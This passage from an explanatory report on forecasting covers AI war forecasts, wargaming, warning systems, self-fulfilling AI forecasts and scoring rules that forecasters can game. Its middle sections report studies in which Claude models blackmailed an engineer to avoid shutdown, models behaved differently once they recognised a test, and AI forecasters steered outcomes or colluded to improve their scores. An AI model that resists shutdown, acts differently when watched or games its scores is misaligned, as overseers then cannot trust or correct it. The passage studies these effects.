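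Newer language models have made the second phase much easier to start. A single general-purpose model can read reports in many languages, list scenarios and give probabilities, and the best systems match superforecasters on ordinary questions. But newer models have no more wars to learn from than older ones did, and they cannot observe a decision that a leader has not yet made.

Testing them is also harder than the study suggests. One of its proposed tests is to give a model the evidence analysts had before Pearl Harbor and see whether it predicts the attack, but a language model's training data already includes accounts of the attack.

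### Language models in an unfolding war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided this problem by using the war on Iran, which began after the models they tested had finished training. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026. At each moment, they gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the news published up to then and asked how likely certain events were, such as Iran disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. They asked 42 questions in total.

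The score was 1 minus the average gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would earn 0.5. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects (0.79) and worst on political signals and on the war's spread to other countries (both 0.67). They were better at tracing how a damaged gas plant leads to higher prices than at judging what a government intended.

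The day before the strikes, all the models' forecasts indicated that war was close, but they differed on the talks under way in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave weight to reports of progress and treated the American build-up largely as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a much lower chance of success, citing the difficulty of reversing such a large deployment.

This does not make Claude the better source of warning. The scoring rule is not proper, so it rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, 0.63, perhaps partly because its forecasts were cautious. The models may also have seen some later news. One answer for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March.

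The study's most important limitation for warning is that it includes no crisis that ended without war. A model that predicted war after every military build-up would have done well on the first day's questions, and the study could not have detected its tendency to raise false alarms.

### An AI adversary

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The two sides then play five turns covering about 24 hours. The prompt instructed the model to weigh Russia's aims, the influence of its institutions and the risks of escalation before choosing one national response each turn.

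When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the boarding party, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. These moves divided the attachés, some of whom wanted to press on while others feared losing the public argument. Experts recognised in the moves Russia's habit of applying pressure just short of open conflict.

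They also found the simulated Russia too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a gesture out of proportion to events, and it raised the pressure step by step whatever NATO did. It explained what a move would achieve, but not why it had rejected the alternatives. Wolfe traces much of this to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not its leader's temperament. The test was a single game, with no human team playing Russia for comparison, and the model is now old.

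These faults would matter in a real crisis. Before deciding whether to call up reserves, a government might want to use a simulated opponent to predict how the real one would react. A simulation that behaves much the same whatever the other side does cannot predict this, and one that never lashes out will make a provocative step look safe. Israel's analysts made a similar mistake in 1973, when they reasoned that Sadat would not start a war he could not win.

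### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system monitors 20 pairs of rival countries for ten years, or 2,400 country-pair-months, and attacks occur in two of them. The system raises an alarm in 90% of the months with an attack and in 5% of the others. On average, it will flag 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 months with an attack and 2,398 × 0.05 ≈ 120 without one, so about 1.5% of its alarms will be correct.

The system is still useful. An alarm raises the chance of attack 18-fold, from 0.08% to 1.5%, and one false alarm a month is few enough for analysts to check. But an alarm alone could not justify calling up an army, which in the earlier example was worthwhile only when the chance of attack was above about 6%. Overall accuracy does not help in judging such a system, because one that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of months, compared with 95% for this one.

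Analysts can raise the share of alarms that are real by looking only where an attack is plausible. *Revenge of the Experts*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, points out that most pairs of countries have no dispute to fight over, so starting from all of them makes almost every warning look alarmist. If both attacks fall within 120 months of open dispute, a system with the same error rates would raise about six false alarms in those months, and 23% of its alarms would be real. In practice, its false alarms will cluster in the tense months, because exercises and angry speeches are common then. If it wrongly flags 30% of the tense months without an attack, the share of real alarms falls to about 5%.

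The 90% figure is also doubtful, because with only two attacks on record, a system that catches half of all attacks has a one-in-four chance of catching both.

Opponents can make all this worse once they learn which signs the system watches, by hiding some and staging others as Egypt did.

| What opponents do | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
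| Nothing | 1.8 | 120 | 1.5% |
| Hide the signs of half the attacks the system would have caught | 0.9 | 120 | 0.7% |
| Also stage enough activity to double the false alarms | 0.9 | 240 | 0.4% |

A month without an alarm also becomes less reassuring, because an attack in such a month is more than five times as likely in the second row as in the first.

Automated warning systems are especially vulnerable to opponents who adapt to the forecast, because an opponent may be able to copy the system. If it uses a commercial model and commercial satellite images, the opponent can buy both, run its own plans through them and revise the plans until the risk score stays low. The opponent can also plant false news for the system to pick up. Testing the system on past wars cannot measure these weaknesses, because those attackers were not trying to fool it.

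### When two warning systems watch each other

If two rivals both use AI warning systems, each may mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Suppose each system measures the other side's military readiness from 0 to 100, and each government raises its own readiness by half a point for every point the rival adds. Country A holds an exercise that adds 10 points. B adds 5, and A responds with another 2.5. Each further response is half the size of the last, so A settles about 13 points above normal and B about 7.

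If each government adds 1.2 points for every point the other adds, B answers the exercise with 12 points. A then rises to 24 above normal, B to 29 and A to 45. After a few more exchanges both are fully mobilised, although neither meant to attack. Both systems would have a good record, because each predicted a build-up that then took place.

Whether the spiral levels off depends on the product of the two responses. If A's is 0.5 and B's is 1.2, the product is 0.6, and the build-up levels off with A at 25 points and B at 30. One restrained government can therefore stop the spiral alone. This may have happened in 1983. PFIAB reports that Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw Soviet aircraft go on higher alert during Able Archer 83 and recommended against raising American readiness in reply. PFIAB thought his recommendation was fortunate, but ill-informed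 because he did not know how afraid Moscow might be.

Automation can speed up the loop in which two states react to each other's forecasts. If officials in each capital spend days arguing over a forecast, a general has time to telephone his counterpart, but that time is lost when two automated systems update every few minutes.

A warning system should at least have a record of its own side's movements, so that analysts can see whether the rival's build-up began before or after those movements. PFIAB found that American officials in the early 1980s often could not match Soviet activity to the secret American activity that might have caused it. Governments can also announce exercises in advance and, as RYaN's history suggests, find out which of their routine actions the other side counts as signs of attack.

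### What to automate and what to leave to people

The case for automation rests on speed, breadth and consistency. Analysts cannot read everything, and they tend to neglect countries that have been quiet. A system can monitor every country continuously and apply the same standard to each, although language models need repeated runs to be consistent. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that agencies cannot track the risks of conflict properly without AI, and that even slightly earlier notice can let them prevent a crisis instead of reacting to it.

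Strategic warning gives leaders days or months, so speed matters less in the decision itself. The strongest argument for handing decisions to machines is extreme time pressure, such as the ten minutes at most that PFIAB estimated Soviet leaders would have had to respond to incoming missiles. In strategic warning, machines can save analysts time while ministers still make the decision.

People also know things the data leave out. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that bread prices matter more to stability in Egypt and oil prices more in Nigeria, and that models tend to predict conflicts like past ones. Human assessments are also easier to explain, and it is clear who is responsible for them. Someone has to answer to the public if a mobilisation starts a war or if a needed mobilisation never happens, and an AI system cannot do that.

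Keeping a person in charge is no safeguard if that person only approves what appears on the screen. An official who dismissed every alarm in the first example would be right more than 98% of the time, and would soon stop reading them. It would help if intelligence analysts followed PFIAB's advice to set out each plausible explanation, with a rough probability and an estimate of the harm if the government wrongly rejected it. A 1.5% chance of attack may justify calling an ally and checking new satellite images, while a 1.5% chance that the other side fears an attack may justify postponing an exercise.

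## Forecasting AI progress when those involved read the forecasts

Forecasts about AI also describe actors who react to them. Developers and investors read them before deciding how much to spend, and governments read them before deciding whether to restrain AI or race to develop it. Language models learn from internet text, so they may also pick up the forecasts' predictions about how AI systems will behave.

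### Moore's law as an industry target

Moore's law shows how a technology forecast can become a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He extended the trend for ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), he recalled that he only wanted to show that chips would make electronics cheap, and had no idea how precise the projection would be. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years.

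By the 1990s companies were working to keep up with Moore's curve. Moore said it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy "in one respect", because firms knew they had to stay on it to remain competitive. He thought it had been a great help to Japanese memory-chip makers, who could now see where the industry was going. The industry's American trade association also drew up road maps for staying on the curve.

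van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, asks whether Moore caused the improvement or whether it would have happened anyway. The curve can't owe everything to the road maps, because chips had followed it closely for its first ten years, long before the association drew them up. Moore also changed the rate when he expected slower progress, which made the target easier to hit. And staying on the curve was expensive. By 1997, he estimated, the industry was spending $20–30 billion a year on research and development.

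### Forecasts that attract money

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) expect a similar effect for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up progress, while pessimistic ones may slow it. They think this has some benefit, since shared expectations can help people coordinate investment, safety research and regulation. But their evidence comes from Moore's law, and they don't measure the effect on AI. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) likewise argues that hype about AI creates the excitement it seems to reflect, but doesn't measure this.

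A forecast can speed up progress and still be wrong. Suppose an AI milestone would arrive in 2036 if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that a published forecast attracts enough money to bring the milestone forward by 0.2 years for each year the forecast date falls before 2036. A forecast of 2031 would then bring the milestone forward to 2035, four years later than predicted.

This feedback also makes some evidence harder to interpret. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as one of the most robust signals of AI timelines, partly because investors are risking their own money. But if investors spend more because they read forecasts of fast progress, their spending is not independent support for those forecasts. Revenue is a better check, because customers mostly pay for what a system can already do.

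Some forecasters are also AI developers who need to raise money. Anthropic, for example, has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but said a more precise one would have been better.

Claims that a particular forecast moved money often lack evidence. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asserts that the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which forecast rapid progress, "probably caused Project Stargate to some extent". The post does not cite anyone who planned Stargate, a huge data-centre venture launched at the White House in January 2025. Minutes or emails showing that investors changed their plans after reading the essay would be evidence for the claim.

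### Governments and AI 2027

A forecast that AI will be dangerous can be self-defeating if governments respond with rules that prevent the danger. It can also be self-fulfilling if each government rushes because it concludes that a rival will develop advanced AI first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models this race using game theory and finds that adding risks shared by all sides could create conditions for cooperation. A forecast that stresses who would win may therefore affect governments differently from one that stresses what everyone could lose.

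Some forecasts depend on their readers agreeing with them. The LessWrong post quotes *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper arguing that states will deter one another from trying to dominate through AI. According to the paper, "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". If governments doubt the argument, the deterrence it predicts may never develop.

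The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Eli Lifland and three others in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research while the United States and China race to build them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team thought the main points were most likely but knew that many specific details, such as the AI's exact goals, were unlikely.

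The scenario reached people close to power. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo for the New York Times podcast Interesting Times. Six days later, the podcast released *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Interesting Times, 2025), in which Douthat and the US vice-president discussed AI, among other subjects. Vance reportedly said he had read the scenario. That would be evidence that someone in the White House read it, but not that it changed a decision.

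Policy advisers openly use forecasts of AI progress to recommend action, which governments may or may not take. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and that Europe therefore needs a preparedness plan.

Exercises are one way to observe how officials might react to a forecast. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series in which participants face an AI crisis in a meeting run by a simulated national security adviser. Organisers could randomly give some groups a forecast of AGI in three years and others a forecast of AGI in fifteen, then compare their decisions to measure the forecast's effect, at least in a game.

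### What the scenario's authors have revised

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists its authors' past forecasts. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The table shows the dates by which two of the authors gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI more strictly than RAND does, requiring AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

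| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers reported the later dates as if the authors had once been confident of 2027. Some compared the year the authors had thought most likely with their new median, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The two can differ widely. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, a 15% chance in each of the next two years, and a 50% chance spread thinly over later decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. Sarma and colleagues also describe Kokotajlo as moving from about 2027 to about 2030, although his median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared.

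The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

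The scenario did worse at predicting how people would react. Its authors say their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. They also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but have seen no sign of this. They were roughly right, however, that Chinese models would be about six months behind American ones.

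The group now forecasts what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it down. Because this forecast is conditional, a law that slows progress would not make it wrong. But a government considering such a law also needs to know the likely dates if it passes. The group says its updated model can help by predicting the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

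### Models trained on predictions about AI

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. If many of these documents depict AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, the model might learn that AI assistants behave this way and then do so itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve.

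*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a small model that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each version then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of imaginary situations. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. For about two-thirds of the questions, the researchers had written training documents about similar situations. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

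| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. Those about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points, and had no effect on questions without matching documents. After further training to turn the models into assistants, the version trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Documents about good behaviour had a larger and more lasting effect. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time,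 compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text.

Removing text about AI helped too, but this doesn't show that forecasts caused the problem, because the filter also removed news, research and fiction. The models were far weaker than leading systems, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test on a larger model, similar to o4-mini, using about 340 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the same documents. The effects on the original questions were as expected, but smaller. In more realistic tests, where the model acted as an agent, whether it had read about good AI, bad AI or neither made no significant overall difference. On a few tests, reading about bad AI led to better behaviour, perhaps because it made the model more sensitive to the issue.

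Anthropic's researchers give pretraining more weight. In one of their tests, some Claude models working at a fictional company blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models relied on what pretraining had taught them about AI. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

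According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that many people wrongly took the research as proof that writing about bad AI is the root cause of misalignment. The objection is fair, because good stories can improve a model whether or not bad ones harmed it. Conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas worked better than the stories.

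Some learned behaviour is easy to override. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 110 billion parameters, roughly 16 times as many as Tice's, on documents about shipping dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when it costs money. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A version trained with 2% of the examples changed to favour profit followed the charter only 13% of the time. This suggests that further training could also override the influence of gloomy forecasts. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so asking a model about its principles was a poor way to predict its choices.

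### Tests that the model recognises

Developers also use staged tests to forecast how a model will behave with real users. But some models show signs of recognising tests, which makes the results less reliable. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of difficult situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. It will misbehave in only 2% of the tests, a fifth of the true rate.

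Publishing a test can make it less reliable, because later models may learn about it in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. They also found that training a model on situations very similar to the test made it behave better on the test but not much better elsewhere. OpenAI warns that training on documents about AI misbehaviour might make models better at recognising tests instead of better behaved.

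Tests that resemble ordinary use are harder for a model to recognise. In one OpenAI test, the model is given real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and writes a new final reply to each. A second model then checks the reasoning the first model wrote before replying for signs of deception.

### How large the effects are

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean" of training text, and that later training shapes a model's behaviour much more. In an Anthropic experiment it cites, training a model on false reports of Claude cheating on tasks made it more likely to cheat, but ordinary further training removed most of the effect. The group has an interest in this conclusion because it writes such scenarios, but the experiments mostly support it. Tice and colleagues added about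 5.5 billion tokens of documents about misaligned AI to get their six-point increase. A 50,000-word scenario is about one eighty-thousandth of that, although articles and discussions about it would add more. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

Forecasts probably also affect the pace of progress much less than computing power and money do, since AI companies have fast-growing revenue to show investors whatever forecasters publish. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, had grown tenfold a year for several years by 2026. But forecasts might influence how much investors spend before the revenue arrives, and nobody seems to have measured this. Researchers could ask investors for their spending plans, show a new forecast to a random half of the investors,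 and ask everyone again a few months later. They should then check what the investors spent, because stated plans may not predict it.

To measure how published forecasts of AI misbehaviour affect models, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same text, but leave the forecasts out of one copy's training. They would then give both copies the same full safety training and compare how they behave in realistic work. Each of Tice's models took about 20,000 hours of computing on one high-end chip, so a small version of the experiment is feasible. Larger models would need separate tests, because Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining has more influence on larger models.

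## Scoring forecasters whose forecasts change outcomes

An agency needs to know which of its analysts forecast well, and a company that builds AI forecasters needs to know the same about its systems. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which rewards honesty only if the forecast can't affect the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper. Boeken and colleagues, who quote him, note that most work on scoring rules still relies on it. When the assumption fails, a forecaster can often get a better score by changing the event.

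### Why the Brier score rewards steering

Suppose an event has a 50% chance if no forecast is published, and publishing one moves that chance eight tenths of the way towards the published number. If the forecast is p, the chance becomes 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5). Only a forecast of 50% matches the chance that results from publishing it.

| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
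|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.226 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.154 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The correct forecast has the worst expected score. Announcing 0% also scores 0.10, because it lowers the true chance to 10%. If the event is a bank failure, the forecaster scores equally well by ruining the bank or saving it.

The expected Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance q, plus q(1 − q), the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows q. An honest forecast of 50% has no gap, but its uncertainty is 0.25. Announcing 100% moves the true chance to 90%, so the gap adds only 0.01 and the uncertainty falls to 0.09.

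Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that if a forecast moves the true chance more than half of the way towards itself, the forecaster always gets the best Brier score by announcing 0% or 100%. Weaker reactions usually lead to milder exaggeration. When the self-consistent forecast is 60%, the best-scoring forecast is about 63% if the chance moves 20% of the way, 80% if it moves 40%, and 100% if it moves 45%. Chan also models the opposite reaction, in which a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when a favourite's supporters stay at home. The forecaster then gains by understating the favourite's chances.

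A different proper scoring rule would not remove the problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for every strictly proper rule, actors can react in a way that leaves only one self-consistent forecast but gives a different forecast a better expected score. If reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except perhaps at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

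One example is a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a bank run. The published forecast changes the probability of a run, and the two match at 10%, 60% and 90%, which are the self-consistent forecasts. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.09, where lower is better. Publishing 100% has an expected score of about 0.054, because the bank then suffers a run about 95% of the time. A system that optimised its score would therefore probably cause a run.

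For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, if the reaction has a known maximum strength. These rules are hardly practical, because one might have to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth.

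Steering can also make a skilled forecaster look incompetent. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, whose model of central bank forecasts came up earlier, also consider a bank that understands how its staff construct their forecast. Suppose that half the time the bank removes 65% of the gap between its target and the inflation it expects if it does nothing, and the other half it removes 125%. If that underlying inflation rises by one point, actual inflation rises by 0.05 points on average, but in their equilibrium the staff's best forecast falls by 0.05 points. An evaluator who plots outcomes against forecasts will find a slope of −1 instead of the +1 required by the textbook test, and may conclude that the staff are irrational, even though their forecast is the best one under a squared-error score.

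### When an AI system would learn to steer

Whether an AI system learns to steer outcomes depends on how its developers use the score. In ordinary training, they adjust the system so that its forecasts fit recorded outcomes, without crediting it for having changed those outcomes. In the opening example, a system retrained this way would end up forecasting 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions.

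Developers reward steering if they deploy a hundred versions of a system and keep the one with the best Brier score. In the same example, they would keep a version that announced 0% or 100%. Customers who choose a forecasting service by its track record also reward steering. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes both kinds of selection, along with ways a system could come to steer without them. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Or it might learn to maximise its score on historical data, which it can't influence, and keep doing so after release, when its forecasts can affect outcomes.

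### Why conditional forecasts need new scoring rules

A forecaster can give a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. As an earlier example showed, the forecaster can then misreport the forecast for an action the reader doesn't take, because there is no outcome to check it against. Boeken and colleagues show that the forecaster may also gain by misreporting the forecast for the action the reader does take.

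Suppose an aid agency can fund a cheap scheme with a 10% chance of success or an expensive one with a 50% chance. It will choose the cheap scheme if the forecast for it is at least 20%. If the forecaster honestly reports 10% and 50%, the agency funds the expensive scheme and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the cheap scheme, the agency funds it and the expected score is 0.10. The forecaster gets a better (lower) score by doubling the true probability, even though the agency tests that forecast by funding the scheme.

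Their impossibility theorem generalises this. For any ordinary scoring rule that, like the Brier score, gives better scores for easier events and smaller errors, some way of reacting to forecasts makes a false conditional forecast more rewarding than an honest one, even for the action taken. This holds even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the reader's action and the reader always leaves some chance of taking each action. An evaluator who doesn't know how the reader will react therefore can't rely on an ordinary score. The remedies all require something more, such as control over the reader's decision, repeated outcomes or a second forecaster.

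### Choosing at random

Economists encountered this problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 as a way to guide choices. Traders forecast the result of each option, the organiser picks the one with the best forecast, and only the forecasts for that option are scored.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market puts solar's chance of a profit at two thirds and wind's at two fifths. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert is rewarded for correcting the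 solar forecast. The company's chance of a profit is then one third instead of two fifths.

Chen and colleagues proved that a company can make experts strictly prefer honesty about every option only if it gives itself some chance of choosing each one. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes the corresponding scoring rule, which divides the ordinary score by the probability that the company would choose that option. If the company picks the weaker-looking option 10% of the time, the score for that option is multiplied by ten when it does. Each forecast then has the same weight on average, whichever option looks better, so an expert can't gain by changing the company's choice.

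Occasionally picking the worse option to test forecasts suits frequent, low-stakes decisions. For the energy company, doing so one time in ten lowers the chance of a profit by less than one percentage point. At the border in the earlier example, where an attack is 90% likely without reinforcements and 10% likely with them, it would raise the chance of attack from 10% to 18%. A government could withhold reinforcements only one time in a thousand, but that one case would count a thousand times in the forecaster's record, which would then depend mostly on luck.

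### Paying by results

The first remedy Boeken and colleagues propose is to give the forecaster the same goal as the reader. In the earlier example, where the reader chooses between projects with a 50% and a 25% chance of success, the forecaster could receive one point if the chosen project succeeds. Steering the reader to the worse project would then halve the forecaster's expected reward.

This alone does not reward accuracy, since forecasts of 90% and 10% would lead to the same choice as 50% and 25%. So the evaluator adds a bonus for accuracy about the chosen project. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected results between any two actions, which is 0.25 here. Suppose the bonus is 0.2 times (1 − the Brier score).

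| Forecasts for the two projects | Project chosen | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | First | 0.65 |
| 90% and 25% | First | 0.618 |
| 20% and 25% | Second | 0.4125 |

To set the bonus, the evaluator has to know that the actions differ by at least some minimum amount. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study the case without such knowledge, where an expert recommends an action and the client always takes it. They prove that any payment rule that keeps the recommendation honest amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's results. Such a rule can also reward the expert for stating the expected result truthfully, but when there are more than two possible results, it can't reward honesty about details such as the chance of a particular result.

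A decision maker can learn what an expert believes by selling the expert shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 if the chosen project succeeds, and the first costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. An expert who recommends a project with a 50% chance of success will buy about 50 shares for $12.75 and expect to receive $25, a profit of $12.25. Recommending a project with a 25% chance and buying 25 shares would bring an expected profit of only $3. The number of shares bought gives the expert's forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that experts must not be able to profit when the project goes badly, as they could by selling shares they don't own.

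A government would struggle to use this scoring method for strategic warning. It would first have to say how much a prevented attack is worth compared with the cost of calling up reserves. The analyst's reward would depend mostly on what ministers and enemies did. If attacks come once in a decade, most analysts would collect the same reward whatever they wrote.

### Scoring only the gap

The second remedy from Boeken and colleagues removes the part of the Brier score that a forecaster can improve by steering. The evaluator estimates only the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, using several outcomes that followed the same forecast. If the event happened in a share s of n cases, and the forecast was f, the estimate is

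(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the gap due to chance. In the opening example, a forecaster who publishes 50% has a true gap of zero. One who publishes 100%, after which the event happens 90% of the time, has a squared gap of 0.01, so the honest forecaster who published 50% now has the better expected score.

The estimate is right on average, but any single one can be far off, or even negative. With 20 cases, chance typically moves the honest forecaster's estimate by nearly 0.02, more than the difference between the two forecasters. With 100 cases the difference is usually visible. The method therefore suits a model that issues the same forecast for many patients or borrowers. It can't score a forecast about a single war, because the formula needs at least two outcomes for each action.

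The gap also doesn't measure how informative a forecast is, so someone who gives the average rate every time can score a perfect zero. Nor does it distinguish good self-consistent forecasts from bad ones. If forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run are both self-consistent, they score equally well.

### Forecasters who compete

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the reader always takes the action with the best forecast, no score that treats all outcomes alike can keep a single forecaster honest. Hudson avoids this problem by using at least two forecasters. Each one's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. If a forecaster steers the reader towards an event that is easier to predict, the others' accuracy improves too, so the forecaster gains nothing.

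Suppose Ann and Ben both know that two projects have a 50% and a 25% chance of success. The reader takes the higher forecast for each project and picks the project with the highest. If Ann reports 20% for the first project, the reader still believes Ben's 50% and chooses it. Ann's expected Brier score is 0.34 against Ben's 0.25, so she loses by 0.09. If she instead inflates the second project to 60%, the reader chooses it, and she loses by 0.1225. In both cases she loses by the squared difference between her forecast and the true probability. Ben's score serves as the estimate of unavoidable uncertainty, which the gap method gets from repeated cases.

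Hudson also proved that among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Zero-sum scores remove forecasters' reason to lie about actions nobody takes, but don't give them a reason to be honest about those actions.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, steering can again improve a forecaster's score. Suppose Ann knows that the second project has a 25% chance, while Ben thinks it has 40%. If the reader averages their forecasts and both report honestly, the reader picks the first project, on which Ann and Ben tie. If Ann instead reports 10% for the first project, its average drops to 30%, below the second project's 32.5%. The reader then picks the second project, where Ann beats Ben by 0.0225, and her false 10% is never checked against an outcome. Using the most favourable forecast instead of the average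 would prevent this trick, but the reader would then rely on whoever was most overoptimistic.

Forecasters could also collude. If Ann and Ben agree to publish the same false number, both score zero, the same as if both were honest. Either could win points by breaking the agreement, so a one-time agreement is fragile, but an outside payment or the prospect of many more contests could sustain it. Two copies of one AI model might publish the same false number without any agreement. A third forecaster who was honest, well informed and independent would outscore them both.

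Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated reader chose among the actions, and training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing that choice. Networks trained on ordinary accuracy became very accurate about the actions the reader took but less accurate overall, and the reader's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scores, accuracy across all the actions kept rising, and so did the reader's results. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. It worked best when the two competing forecasts differed, which is some reassurance about the assumption of shared knowledge. The results show that the method can work, but because the networks' world was artificial, they are weak evidence about forecasts of wars or markets.

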